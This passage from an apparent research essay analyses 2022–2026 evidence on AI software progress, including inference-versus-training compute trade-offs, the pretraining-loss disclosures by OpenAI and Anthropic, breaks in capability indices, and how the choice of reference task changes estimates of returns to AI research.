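This multiplier reflects only the few points that Ord found at equal length when I is small, but nearly the whole difference between GPT-4o and o1 when I is large. Ho and Berg's figure mixes the two because it compares the old method at a small I with the new one at a large I.

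A base model does better with many attempts if something can pick out the correct one. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using small chess models. They pretrained the models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions. Reinforcement learning made the first attempt much more likely to be right, but for the larger models it barely changed how often at least one of 16 attempts was right. One of these larger models, given 16 attempts and a reliable checker before reinforcement learning, would therefore do at least about as well as the same model with one attempt afterward.

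On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes lifted correct moves that had started with less than a 5% chance into the model's top three. It also made some wrong moves more likely, which helps explain why the 16-attempt score hardly changed.

### The exchange rate between training and inference

If extra inference compute can replace training compute, there should be an exchange rate between them. GATE put it at one to two orders of magnitude of inference for one of training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimated the rate from benchmark results for released models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed about 111,000 inference tokens, while models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed about 1.6 million. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 14,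 which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude.

The difference in inference compute is probably smaller than the difference in tokens, because models trained with less compute tend to be smaller and use less compute per token. If model size and data grow in proportion, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third as many parameters. Fourteen times as many tokens would then require about 4.5 times as much inference compute. This correction is rough, since developers often train smaller models on more data than it assumes. Ruiloba Portilla also averaged over whichever models existed, so differences in software may have affected the result.

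The rate also varies between tasks. OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models on the same day, and the larger one used nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, each additional inference token helped the larger model about five times as much as the smaller one, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more per token.

The exchange also has a limit, since in every half-year that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores eventually stopped rising as models used more tokens, although the useful number of tokens generally grew over time. He was assessing the proposal to cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, and concluded that inference scaling weakens such a cap but does not make it useless.

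The limit depends partly on how researchers run the test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave the models far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, increasing the token budget from 1 million to 10 million raised scores by an average of 11.7 points, though the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, an increase from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, more tokens added almost nothing.

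On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 9.3 points when the models got no feedback and 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was correct. People using AI on a real problem often can't tell the model whether its answer is correct.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models generally stopped improving at smaller budgets than the newer ones, so the gap between generations was wider at 10 million tokens than at 1 million. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and by solving tasks more reliably. Token savings on tasks that models could already do were less consistent, and there was no significant saving on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a curve over inference compute. An efficiency multiplier should be reported the same way, because it can differ at every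 point on that curve.

### Ord's argument about costs

A company can spread the one-time cost of training over all its users, but it pays for inference with every answer. If most of the gain from reasoning comes from longer thinking, this kind of software progress is more expensive than its training multiplier suggests. Ord also argued that developers get poor returns from scaling up reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) recounts his comparison of the two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

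In its reply, Epoch AI accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer answers productive, and that extra inference often raises scores more efficiently than extra reinforcement learning does. But the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. OpenAI's charts have no numbers on the compute axes and only a few points each, and better algorithms can change how steeply scores rise with compute. In one study, an improved method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used. If that held at larger scale, it would cancel the disadvantage Ord calculated, since doubling the slope turns 10,000-fold into 100-fold. The study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so nobody outside the companies knows whether the gain holds at that scale.

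The inference cost of a given capability also falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year overall, the same range as in *The Price of Progress*. It cautions that part of the fall comes from distillation, and that distilled models are more brittle than one would expect from their benchmark scores. Falling costs help people who can wait, but not a company that needs the best available model now, which is the case Ord had in mind.

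Redwood Research, in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, objects that rising costs have two causes. A model that does a ten-hour job will usually need more tokens than one that does a one-hour job, just as a person would need more time. Higher spending replaces ability only if it rises as a fraction of what a human would charge for the same task. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models completing longer tasks at about the same fraction of human cost, but it illustrates this with made-up data. Even if that suspicion is wrong, the distinction is useful for efficiency comparisons, because extra tokens replace better training on a fixed set of exam questions, while on longer and longer software projects some of them are needed because there is more work to do.

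### Why the base model matters

Ho and Berg measured the gain at the scale of models like GPT-4o, and it may be different elsewhere. In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on models with different amounts of pretraining and found that performance P followed

P = f(L) + g × (log10 C − log10 C₀)

where L is the pretraining loss, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. A lower pretraining loss meant better performance after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The slope g, the gain from each tenfold increase in C, was larger for models pretrained on more games. They found the same pattern when they trained a language model with a billion parameters on mathematical text, using between 10 and 200 billion tokens.

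Reasoning training is therefore probably a scale-dependent improvement, at least at the small sizes tested. Anson Ho similarly writes in Epoch AI's essay on software progress that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. A researcher who had tested it in 2019 would have found a multiplier near 1.

The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning also changes with the total budget. In Shen and colleagues' best runs with a 20-million-parameter chess model, the share used for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Ho and Berg could almost ignore this share because it was small for the first reasoning models. For a model that uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, leaving it out would double the multiplier.

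The 2025 estimate is hard to update while companies keep their reinforcement learning compute secret. Ho's February 2026 list of estimates still gave the original tenfold figure for reasoning models.

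## Pretraining loss and capability indices from 2022 to 2026

Companies still don't disclose how much compute they spend on reinforcement learning, but in late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic published pretraining losses that they had kept private. Researchers can now compare those losses with capability indices for the same models. At OpenAI, loss hardly changed from 2023 to 2025, while capabilities improved faster than before. In 2026 loss began to fall several times faster, but the indices kept rising at the same pace.

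OpenAI published its numbers to support a safety proposal. Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity as a common measure, and accepted that the data would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a set milestone.

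### Flat loss and faster progress, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's loss on its held-out code barely changed between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, which scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz infers that nearly all of OpenAI's other progress in those years came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

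*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and o3 scored 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-5, released months after o3, scores about 150.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each 2.7-fold increase in training compute adds about 6.5 points to ECI. At that rate, the 22-point difference corresponds to about a 30-fold increase in effective compute. Measured by pretraining loss, the multiplier is about 1. The 30-fold figure also includes the benefit of o3's longer thinking and any extra compute that OpenAI spent on training it, so the multiplier for better training methods alone must be smaller.

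The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until mid-to-late 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. To test whether this was a real acceleration, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to early data on four measures of capability. It checked how well each curve predicted later models, then added one more data point and repeated the test. For ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

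Several other accelerating curves fit each measure nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. The three measures also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reasoning models have an advantage, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than if they covered unrelated skills.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, tests whether models can write machine-learning code for unusual problems. It showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that the test's conditions may explain this, since models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such settings. Also, only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect.

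A longer series supports the same conclusion. *WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026) converts the benchmark's scores into the time human experts would need, as predicted by a language model. The best models rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and one exponential with a doubling time of 4.8 months fits the whole series. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, reached 6.2 hours in September 2024, so the doubling time was a little under 4 months up to its release and about 6.5 months afterward. The error bars are wide, and the first period includes any jump from o1-preview itself, but these data don't suggest that progress doubled in speed after 2024.

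### The break in February 2026

Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss (log-perplexity) fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model, which has an even lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra.

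The factor of seven is uncertain because it is estimated from only 13 models. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors from 4 to 10, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Neither ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI) shows a matching break. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used MCI in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

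A difference in scale between pretraining loss and ECI can't explain the mismatch. If ECI depended only on loss, through some smooth curve, its growth rate would be the slope of that curve times the rate at which loss falls. The slope would be practically the same just before and just after February 2026, so if loss suddenly began falling seven times as fast, ECI would also begin growing seven times as fast. ECI must therefore depend on something besides loss, or else the break in loss is not real.

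On December 5, 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich proposed a candidate for the missing factor. They think models also differ in how well they use large numbers of output tokens, for example to reason at length. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores even if the base model's loss barely changes. The balance between the two kinds of progress has changed over time at OpenAI, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. Techkoll notes that they published this as a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports and which doesn't necessarily represent METR's view.

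The hypothesis easily explains 2024 and 2025, when loss was flat and models were learning to use long chains of thought. It explains 2026 less well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ECI rises by 15 points a year, 2 from lower loss and 13 from better use of tokens. If loss then falls seven times as fast, it contributes 14 points, and ECI stays on its old trend only if the contribution from token use drops from 13 points to 1 at the same time. Such a drop is possible, since a company might move researchers and chips from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but it would have to be almost exactly the right size.

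The coincidence disappears if falling loss contributes very little to the index. If it had been adding half a point a year, the acceleration in loss would have added only 3 more points a year, which a few months of noisy scores could easily hide. But the acceleration would then matter much less than the factor of seven suggests.

### Is the break a measurement artifact?

Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's chart might come from how the company measured loss. One possible problem is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well overall has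 an average loss of 1.00, so it looks worse.

An uncorrected switch at GPT-4o can't cause a break two years later, but it could hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That would make the early trend too flat and the factor of seven too large.

Ord is also concerned about the choice of text. Developers have trained recent models with more focus on code, so loss on code may have improved more than loss on text in general. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) expects some future gains to come from decisions such as how much code to include in the training mix.

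The best evidence on this comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) measured the loss of open-weight base models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three collections correlated strongly, and his main result, on how loss relates to ECI, barely depended on which one he used. This is some reassurance about code, but correlations between individual datasets were weaker, and OpenAI's held-out code is a single small dataset. Ivanov's results also can't show whether OpenAI's chart would have the same shape on other text.

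Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artifact, and Anthropic's data give his view some support. On December 4 Anthropic published its own loss curve, measured on different text, so a flaw peculiar to OpenAI's test set would not affect it. METR's researchers think that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than at OpenAI. An artifact may therefore explain part of the size of OpenAI's break, but probably not all of it.

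### Delayed pretraining work

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more mundane explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, came a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research progress coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements, and then quickly trained larger models with computing power that it had available but had not been using for pretraining.

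gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, while outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. OpenAI would therefore have had time for another scale-up, and runs could also overlap. gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened, only that it should be the default explanation unless another is better.

The scaling formula for loss L, with its floor E and exponent α, gives another reason to take this explanation seriously. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, then

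yearly fall in loss ≈ α × (L − E) × ln G

α, L and E are the same just before and just after the break, so ln G must have risen 7.1-fold. This means the new yearly growth factor is the old one raised to the power 7.1.

| Growth in effective pretraining compute before the break | Growth needed after it |
|---|---|
| 1.3-fold a year | 6.4-fold a year |
| 2-fold a year | 137-fold a year |
| 10-fold a year | 13-million-fold a year |

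Only the first row is believable. If OpenAI's effective pretraining compute had been growing tenfold a year, as Ho estimates for software progress in training as a whole, no plausible acceleration could have made loss fall seven times faster. The data make much more sense if OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stalled. This calculation assumes that α and E stayed the same, and a better training mix could lower the floor for code. Even so, the sevenfold change probably reflects OpenAI's slow progress before 2026 as much as its fast progress afterward.

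According to Techkoll, METR's researchers think the break may be clearer at OpenAI partly because OpenAI's loss was relatively flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different text, so their losses aren't directly comparable. But the steady decline in Anthropic's loss also suggests that the long plateau was a problem at OpenAI rather than a limit of pretraining.

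This explanation implies that the fast stretch is temporary, because the backlog of improvements will eventually run out. A few more OpenAI models should show whether the explanation is right.

### A real acceleration

The remaining possibility is that AI research has sped up, perhaps because AI systems now do much of the work. The main evidence comes from a different company and a different index. METR examined Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, called AECI, and found that scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence.

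Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the finding seriously because growth in Anthropic's training compute did not speed up over the same period. If progress doubled in speed without faster compute growth, something else must have improved, such as the methods or the amount of research behind them. He also notes METR's view that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

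The size of the acceleration depends on which models are included in the fit. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart in several ways. If Anthropic's larger Mythos models caused a one-time jump, the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for the new models to affect research gave a ratio of 1.69. With the Mythos models left out, the later models in the smaller Opus line improved by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos models, perhaps because Anthropic could distill from Mythos. dprkay also thinks the break may be only noise, since the error bars are very large.

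nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looked at each company separately and found a pattern that the industry-wide trend hides. The 2024 acceleration in ECI was really an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024. They sped up in late 2025, also by about a factor of two, and Anthropic then caught up. Each company therefore had a single break, and the frontier as a whole is not improving four times as fast as it was before 2024.

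nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's break shouldn't have the same cause as OpenAI's, namely large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving about a year later. Many people instead credit coding agents for the second break, although nobody proposed that for the first. This is a good challenge to the AI-assistance explanation of Anthropic's index scores. It can't explain OpenAI's break in loss, however, because reinforcement learning comes after the stage that loss measures.

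An index may also miss a real acceleration. dprkay suggests that ECI could be biased toward straight lines, because people write new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and developers train models in response to benchmarks. ECI did show a break in 2024, so the lack of one in 2026 is some evidence that general progress did not speed up, but the possible bias makes that evidence modest.

### Inferring software progress from each measure

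The four series put the break at different times, or don't show one at all.

| Measure | Models | Date of break | Speed after the break, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | OpenAI's | February 2026 | About 7 times (4 to 10) |
| ECI | The best from any company | Mid-to-late 2024 | About 2 times |
| AECI | Anthropic's | October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| WeirdML | The best from any company | None | Unchanged |

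A forecaster with only OpenAI's loss data would have concluded in late 2025 that the company's software had almost stopped improving, and a few months later that it was improving faster than ever. With only ECI, they would have seen software progress double in speed in 2024 and nothing unusual in 2026. Unlike loss, ECI also reflects gains from reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

Ivanov estimated how much capability progress pretraining loss does not capture. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, corrected their losses for tokenizer differences, and predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. The fit explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. About 52% of the progress (interval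 35% to 75%) would therefore have happened without better base models.

That share would probably be higher for the period when reasoning models first appeared. Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the one-time jump from models without reasoning training to models with it, such as the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. He is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, or whether it would still hold if companies put all their effort into later training because of a limit on loss.

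Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ECI scores with almost no change in loss. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's concerns, a limit on loss would also give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

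Companies might also manipulate the measure. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, even though it can be as capable as any other model.

None of the published charts separates software from hardware, because they plot loss or capability against time. If gw is right, part of OpenAI's improvement in 2026 came from more compute, which is not software progress. Raschka would like OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. Researchers could then compare models with similar losses and calculate how much less compute the newer ones needed, although this multiplier would apply only to predicting OpenAI's code.

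## How the reference task changes estimates of returns to research

Pretraining loss, ECI and WeirdML give different rates of progress for the same years, and a forecaster estimating r, the returns to software research, has to choose one of them. Published estimates of r range from about 0.8 to about 4, and changing the task used to measure efficiency is sometimes enough to move an estimate across the threshold of 1.

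### Dividing one growth rate by another

Most estimates of r start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research improves a technology:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ / A^β

A is the level of the technology, here software efficiency, and R is research input, such as the number of researchers. λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, β measures how much harder progress gets as A rises, and θ is a constant. r equals λ/β.

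If A grows at a steady rate, the right-hand side stays constant, so R^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. With g_A and g_R for the (logarithmic) growth rates of efficiency and research input, this means λ × g_R = β × g_A, and therefore

r = g_A / g_R

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the naive method. It needs only two numbers. In image classification, for example, efficiency doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of people publishing grew by almost 90% a year. The ratio is 1.45.

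The ratio g_A / g_R equals r only if growth is steady. According to the equation, progress slows when β × g_A is larger than λ × g_R, which means g_A / g_R is larger than r. The naive method therefore overestimates r when progress is slowing and underestimates it when progress is speeding up.

The error can be large. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, became about 55% more efficient each year while the number of tests its developers ran grew 23% a year, so the naive method gives an r of 2.4, which suggests an explosion. Erdil and colleagues got an r of 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, when they fitted the equation to 255 measurements of the program's strength. This better estimate is weak evidence for a fizzle. With their fitted λ and β, tests growing at 23% a year would support long-run efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, and growth would take a decade or more to settle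 at that rate.

### Published estimates and what they hold fixed

Erdil and colleagues estimated r in five software fields.

| Field | What old and new software had to match | Growth of efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Accuracy | Doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | Performance after less training data | Doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
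| Logic-formula solvers | Formulas solved | Doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming | Problems solved | Doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |
| Computer chess | Playing strength | About 55% a year, since 2013 | 0.8 (standard error 0.15) |

The ranges in the first four rows are 90% intervals. These estimates measure research input by the number of people who published papers in each field, except in chess, where they use the number of tests. Each of the four fields had a single growth figure for efficiency, which the estimates combine with a very broad prior that gave r a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5. A single figure narrows that range a great deal, but it can't show whether the equation describes the field at all. The solver figure is particularly rough because it combines a finding that better software had helped at least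 as much as better hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

Erdil and colleagues warn that efficiency is not really a single number, because progress can be faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad one. In image classification, one of the fields they study, the naive r for the same research community varies widely with the efficiency rate used, even with the same growth in authors. With the rates that Erdil and Besiroglu found at different accuracies, r is 1.7 at 60% accuracy, 2.4 at 84% and about 19 at 88%. With Hernandez and Brown's rate at AlexNet's accuracy, it is 0.8, although their data stop in 2019.

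The reinforcement learning figure also depends on the target level of play. Eth and Davidson report that the data needed to play Atari games halved every 10 to 18 months, depending on that level. Using a halving time of 18 months instead of 11 lowers the naive r from 1.66 to 1.01.

Koch and colleagues found a ninefold speed-up on linear programming problems that both old and new solvers could handle, which corresponds to the 6.3-year doubling time. On mixed-integer problems the speed-up was 50-fold. If research input grew equally fast for both, r would be 2.7 for mixed-integer programming, compared with a naive estimate of 1.5 for linear programming.

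Eth and Davidson started from these estimates and gave the most weight to image classification, because it is the closest to modern AI. They added a rough estimate for algorithms in general. Across many classes of algorithm, the median improvement on very large problems was 28% a year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew about 7% a year, which gives an r of around 4. The median is a shaky summary, though, because close to half of the classes hardly improved, and r for those is near zero.

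They then adjusted their estimate upward twice. Combining better training with improvements such as fine-tuning and faster inference might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities that efficiency measures miss might plausibly double it again. Their best guess for r was about 1 to 4. The range therefore combines measured efficiency on old tasks with a guess about new ones, and the guess accounts for most of the difference between 1.4 and 4.

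Other forecasters simplify these results further. *GATE* uses a single value of 1.25 for software and cites image classification and chess, for which Erdil and colleagues found 1.4 and 0.8, respectively.

In a February 2026 Epoch AI essay on software progress, Anson Ho describes existing estimates of r as very uncertain, with values on both sides of 1. He says they rely on his team's 2024 figure of threefold yearly progress. His newer guess is tenfold for all of training, which he expects to raise r several-fold. The ratio formula implies that r would only about double, because ln 10 / ln 3 is 2.1. Under the same formula, his 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold a year would turn an r of 1 into anything from 0.6 to 3.6.

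He is also unsure whether software progress was already that fast before companies began investing heavily in post-training. If it sped up only recently, a forecaster can't estimate returns to research by dividing today's tenfold gain by the growth of research input in earlier years.

### A shift in the middle of the data

An invented example shows how a change of paradigm affects the ratio. Suppose research input doubles every year for six years. For the first four years, efficiency on every task grows 2.5-fold a year. Then a new paradigm arrives, and for the last two years efficiency grows 1.2-fold a year at predicting text but tenfold a year at mathematics.

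| Reference task | Total gain in efficiency | r, first four years | r, last two years | r, all six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | 56-fold | 1.32 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Mathematics | 3,900-fold | 1.32 | 3.32 | 1.99 |

The six-year estimate of r for text is (4 × ln 2.5 + 2 × ln 1.2) / (6 × ln 2), or about 0.97. Replacing ln 1.2 with ln 10 gives the estimate for mathematics, about 1.99. Two forecasters with the same history would therefore disagree about an intelligence explosion if one used text as the reference task and the other used mathematics. Suppose the first doubling of software after automation takes a month. Under the text estimate, each later doubling takes about 2% longer than the one before. Under the mathematics estimate, each takes 29% less time, and the whole infinite series of doublings would finish in three and a half months if no physical limit stopped it.

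The estimates also depend on which years the data cover. If the data ended after five years, r would be 1.11 for text and 1.72 for mathematics. Adding one more year moves the text estimate from above the threshold to below it.

If the old method could not do a task at any budget, the multiplier over it is undefined, and so is the six-year r. A forecaster could measure from when the new method first did the task, but would then have two years of data from the period when improvements are probably easiest to find.

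None of these ratios is a true r from the Jones equation, because growth was not steady. Progress in mathematics jumped in the fifth year even though research input kept growing at the same rate. The equation can describe that only with a one-time jump in A or a change in θ, λ or β.

Part of the gap between the two tasks may also come from the denominator of r, research input. Suppose the share of researchers working on mathematics rises from 10% to 60% over the last two years. Total research input grows fourfold, but input to mathematics grows 24-fold, and r for mathematics over those years drops from 3.32 to 1.45. The share working on text falls from 90% to 40%, which raises r for text from 0.26 to 0.63. Erdil and colleagues found no principled way to choose between narrow and broad measures of research input, and narrow measures often grow much faster because they start from a small base.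 Dividing progress on a narrow task by growth in total research input overstates r for a field whose share of researchers is rising.

### Units and the threshold of 1

The numerator also depends on units in a way that the choice of task can hide. Suppose one researcher measures software by A and another by S = A^k. When A doubles, S grows by a factor of 2^k. The growth rate of S is therefore k times the growth rate of A, and

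r measured with S = k × (r measured with A)

With k = 2, an r of 0.7 becomes 1.4. The software and the research behind it are the same, so the threshold must also change.

The threshold of 1 assumes that twice the software means twice the research labor. Suppose instead that each doubling of the chosen measure multiplies the research that AI systems can do by 2^h. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − h) times as long as the last, instead of 2^(1/r − 1) times. Progress accelerates when this is less than 1, which means

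r × h > 1

Squaring the measure of software doubles r and halves h, so their product stays the same. r can be compared with 1 only if h is 1, meaning that one doubling of software is worth one doubling of research labor. Eth and Davidson define their unit of software so that h equals 1, but nobody knows what h is for the measures in the historical data, such as the efficiency of reaching AlexNet's accuracy.

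A chess program's Elo rating rises by a roughly constant amount each time its computing time doubles. Erdil and colleagues converted a rating gain of E points into an efficiency gain of e^(E/143), so about 99 points count as one doubling of efficiency. The 143 comes from the Stockfish project's data on how much strength a faster computer adds. If a doubling of speed added 198 points, k would be one half, and their estimate of r would be 0.41 instead of 0.825.

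Their rule for choosing a measure is that steady exponential growth in research should eventually produce steady exponential growth in A. This excludes raw Elo points, which would then grow linearly. The rule doesn't determine k, because any power of an exponential is also an exponential.

Efficiency in training and in running a model can also need separate measures, since shrinking a model saves more compute in training than in use. If all software progress came from smaller models, an r of 1.4 measured by training efficiency would be 0.7 measured by the number of AI researchers a company could run. Eth and Davidson expect the two kinds of efficiency to grow at similar rates in practice, since some improvements help only with running a model.

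A paradigm shift makes the conversion even harder because k changes. In the example with text and mathematics, the two measures of efficiency are identical for four years, so k is 1. After the shift, mathematics efficiency grows as the 12.6th power of text efficiency (ln 10 / ln 1.2), so no single conversion works for the whole period. A forecaster who compared the two measures before the shift would have found that they agreed perfectly.

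### Errors and their direction

Measurements of r on real data combine several errors, some of which push r up and others down.

Old, saturated tasks make estimates of r too low. When models are close to the best possible score, or good enough that nobody tries to improve further, developers have little reason to look for ways to reach the old target with less compute. Few new models are then built to reach it efficiently, so measured progress slows although actual progress hasn't. A target just below the old method's ceiling makes estimates of r too high, as with the 88% accuracy target for image classifiers.

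Estimates of r are too high when researchers pick tasks because the new method excels at them. A forecaster who measures the gain from reasoning models only on competition mathematics will overestimate how much software has improved for the average task. Developers also train models specifically to do well on popular benchmarks. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more skeptical of fast progress, because models generalize to some extent.

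Growing compute also makes estimates of r too high if new methods owed part of their gain to larger training runs. The scaled-down comparison that Davidson proposes would correct for this, but Cunningham and colleagues raise another reason why the size of the correction during an intelligence explosion is uncertain. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because companies kept scaling up. With fixed compute, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past data would then understate what research could achieve without more compute.

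Ho and colleagues' threefold figure leaves out post-training, which makes r too low. Anthropic has published an informal estimate that post-training adds another threefold gain a year. Multiplying the two gives ninefold, which doubles r. Eth and Davidson use Anthropic's estimate to support one of their upward adjustments. They also warn against double counting, because a company can use more efficient training to build a cheaper model or a better one, but can't put the whole gain into both.

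Finally, an incomplete count of research input makes estimates of r too high. Counting authors leaves out the compute researchers use for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs, and another that the world's total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. They suggest averaging the growth rates of human researchers, experimental compute and the inference compute used for research, weighted by how much companies spend on each, but companies have not published those figures.

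The input may even have little effect on the output. When Erdil and colleagues applied the same equation to productivity in the whole US economy, they couldn't reject the hypothesis that the measured number of researchers had no effect. They could reject it for chess, but they didn't correct for the possibility that developers worked more when progress looked promising.

The errors differ in size and may not cancel. Doubling r for post-training more than offsets the one-quarter reduction in Davidson's hypothetical example of growing compute, but neither number comes from measurements of a frontier company.

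### One paradigm or several

One response is to estimate r only from years in which researchers worked within a single paradigm. The steady-growth assumption is then more plausible, old and new methods can reach the same targets, and different reference tasks are more likely to give similar estimates. In the invented example, both tasks give 1.32 for the first four years. The estimate also suits a forecaster who expects the first automated researchers to mostly refine existing methods.

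A paradigm becomes harder to improve as researchers use up its best ideas, but research also produces the gains from moving to a new one. An estimate of returns to research that excludes paradigm shifts would miss those gains. For example, an estimate based only on LSTMs up to 2017 would not include the value of the research that produced the transformer.

Estimating r across shifts includes those gains, but there have been very few shifts. Language models went through perhaps two in the last decade, so one more or fewer in the data would change the estimate greatly. Much of the gain from the transformer also appeared only as companies trained larger models, and AI researchers with fixed hardware could not repeat that part.

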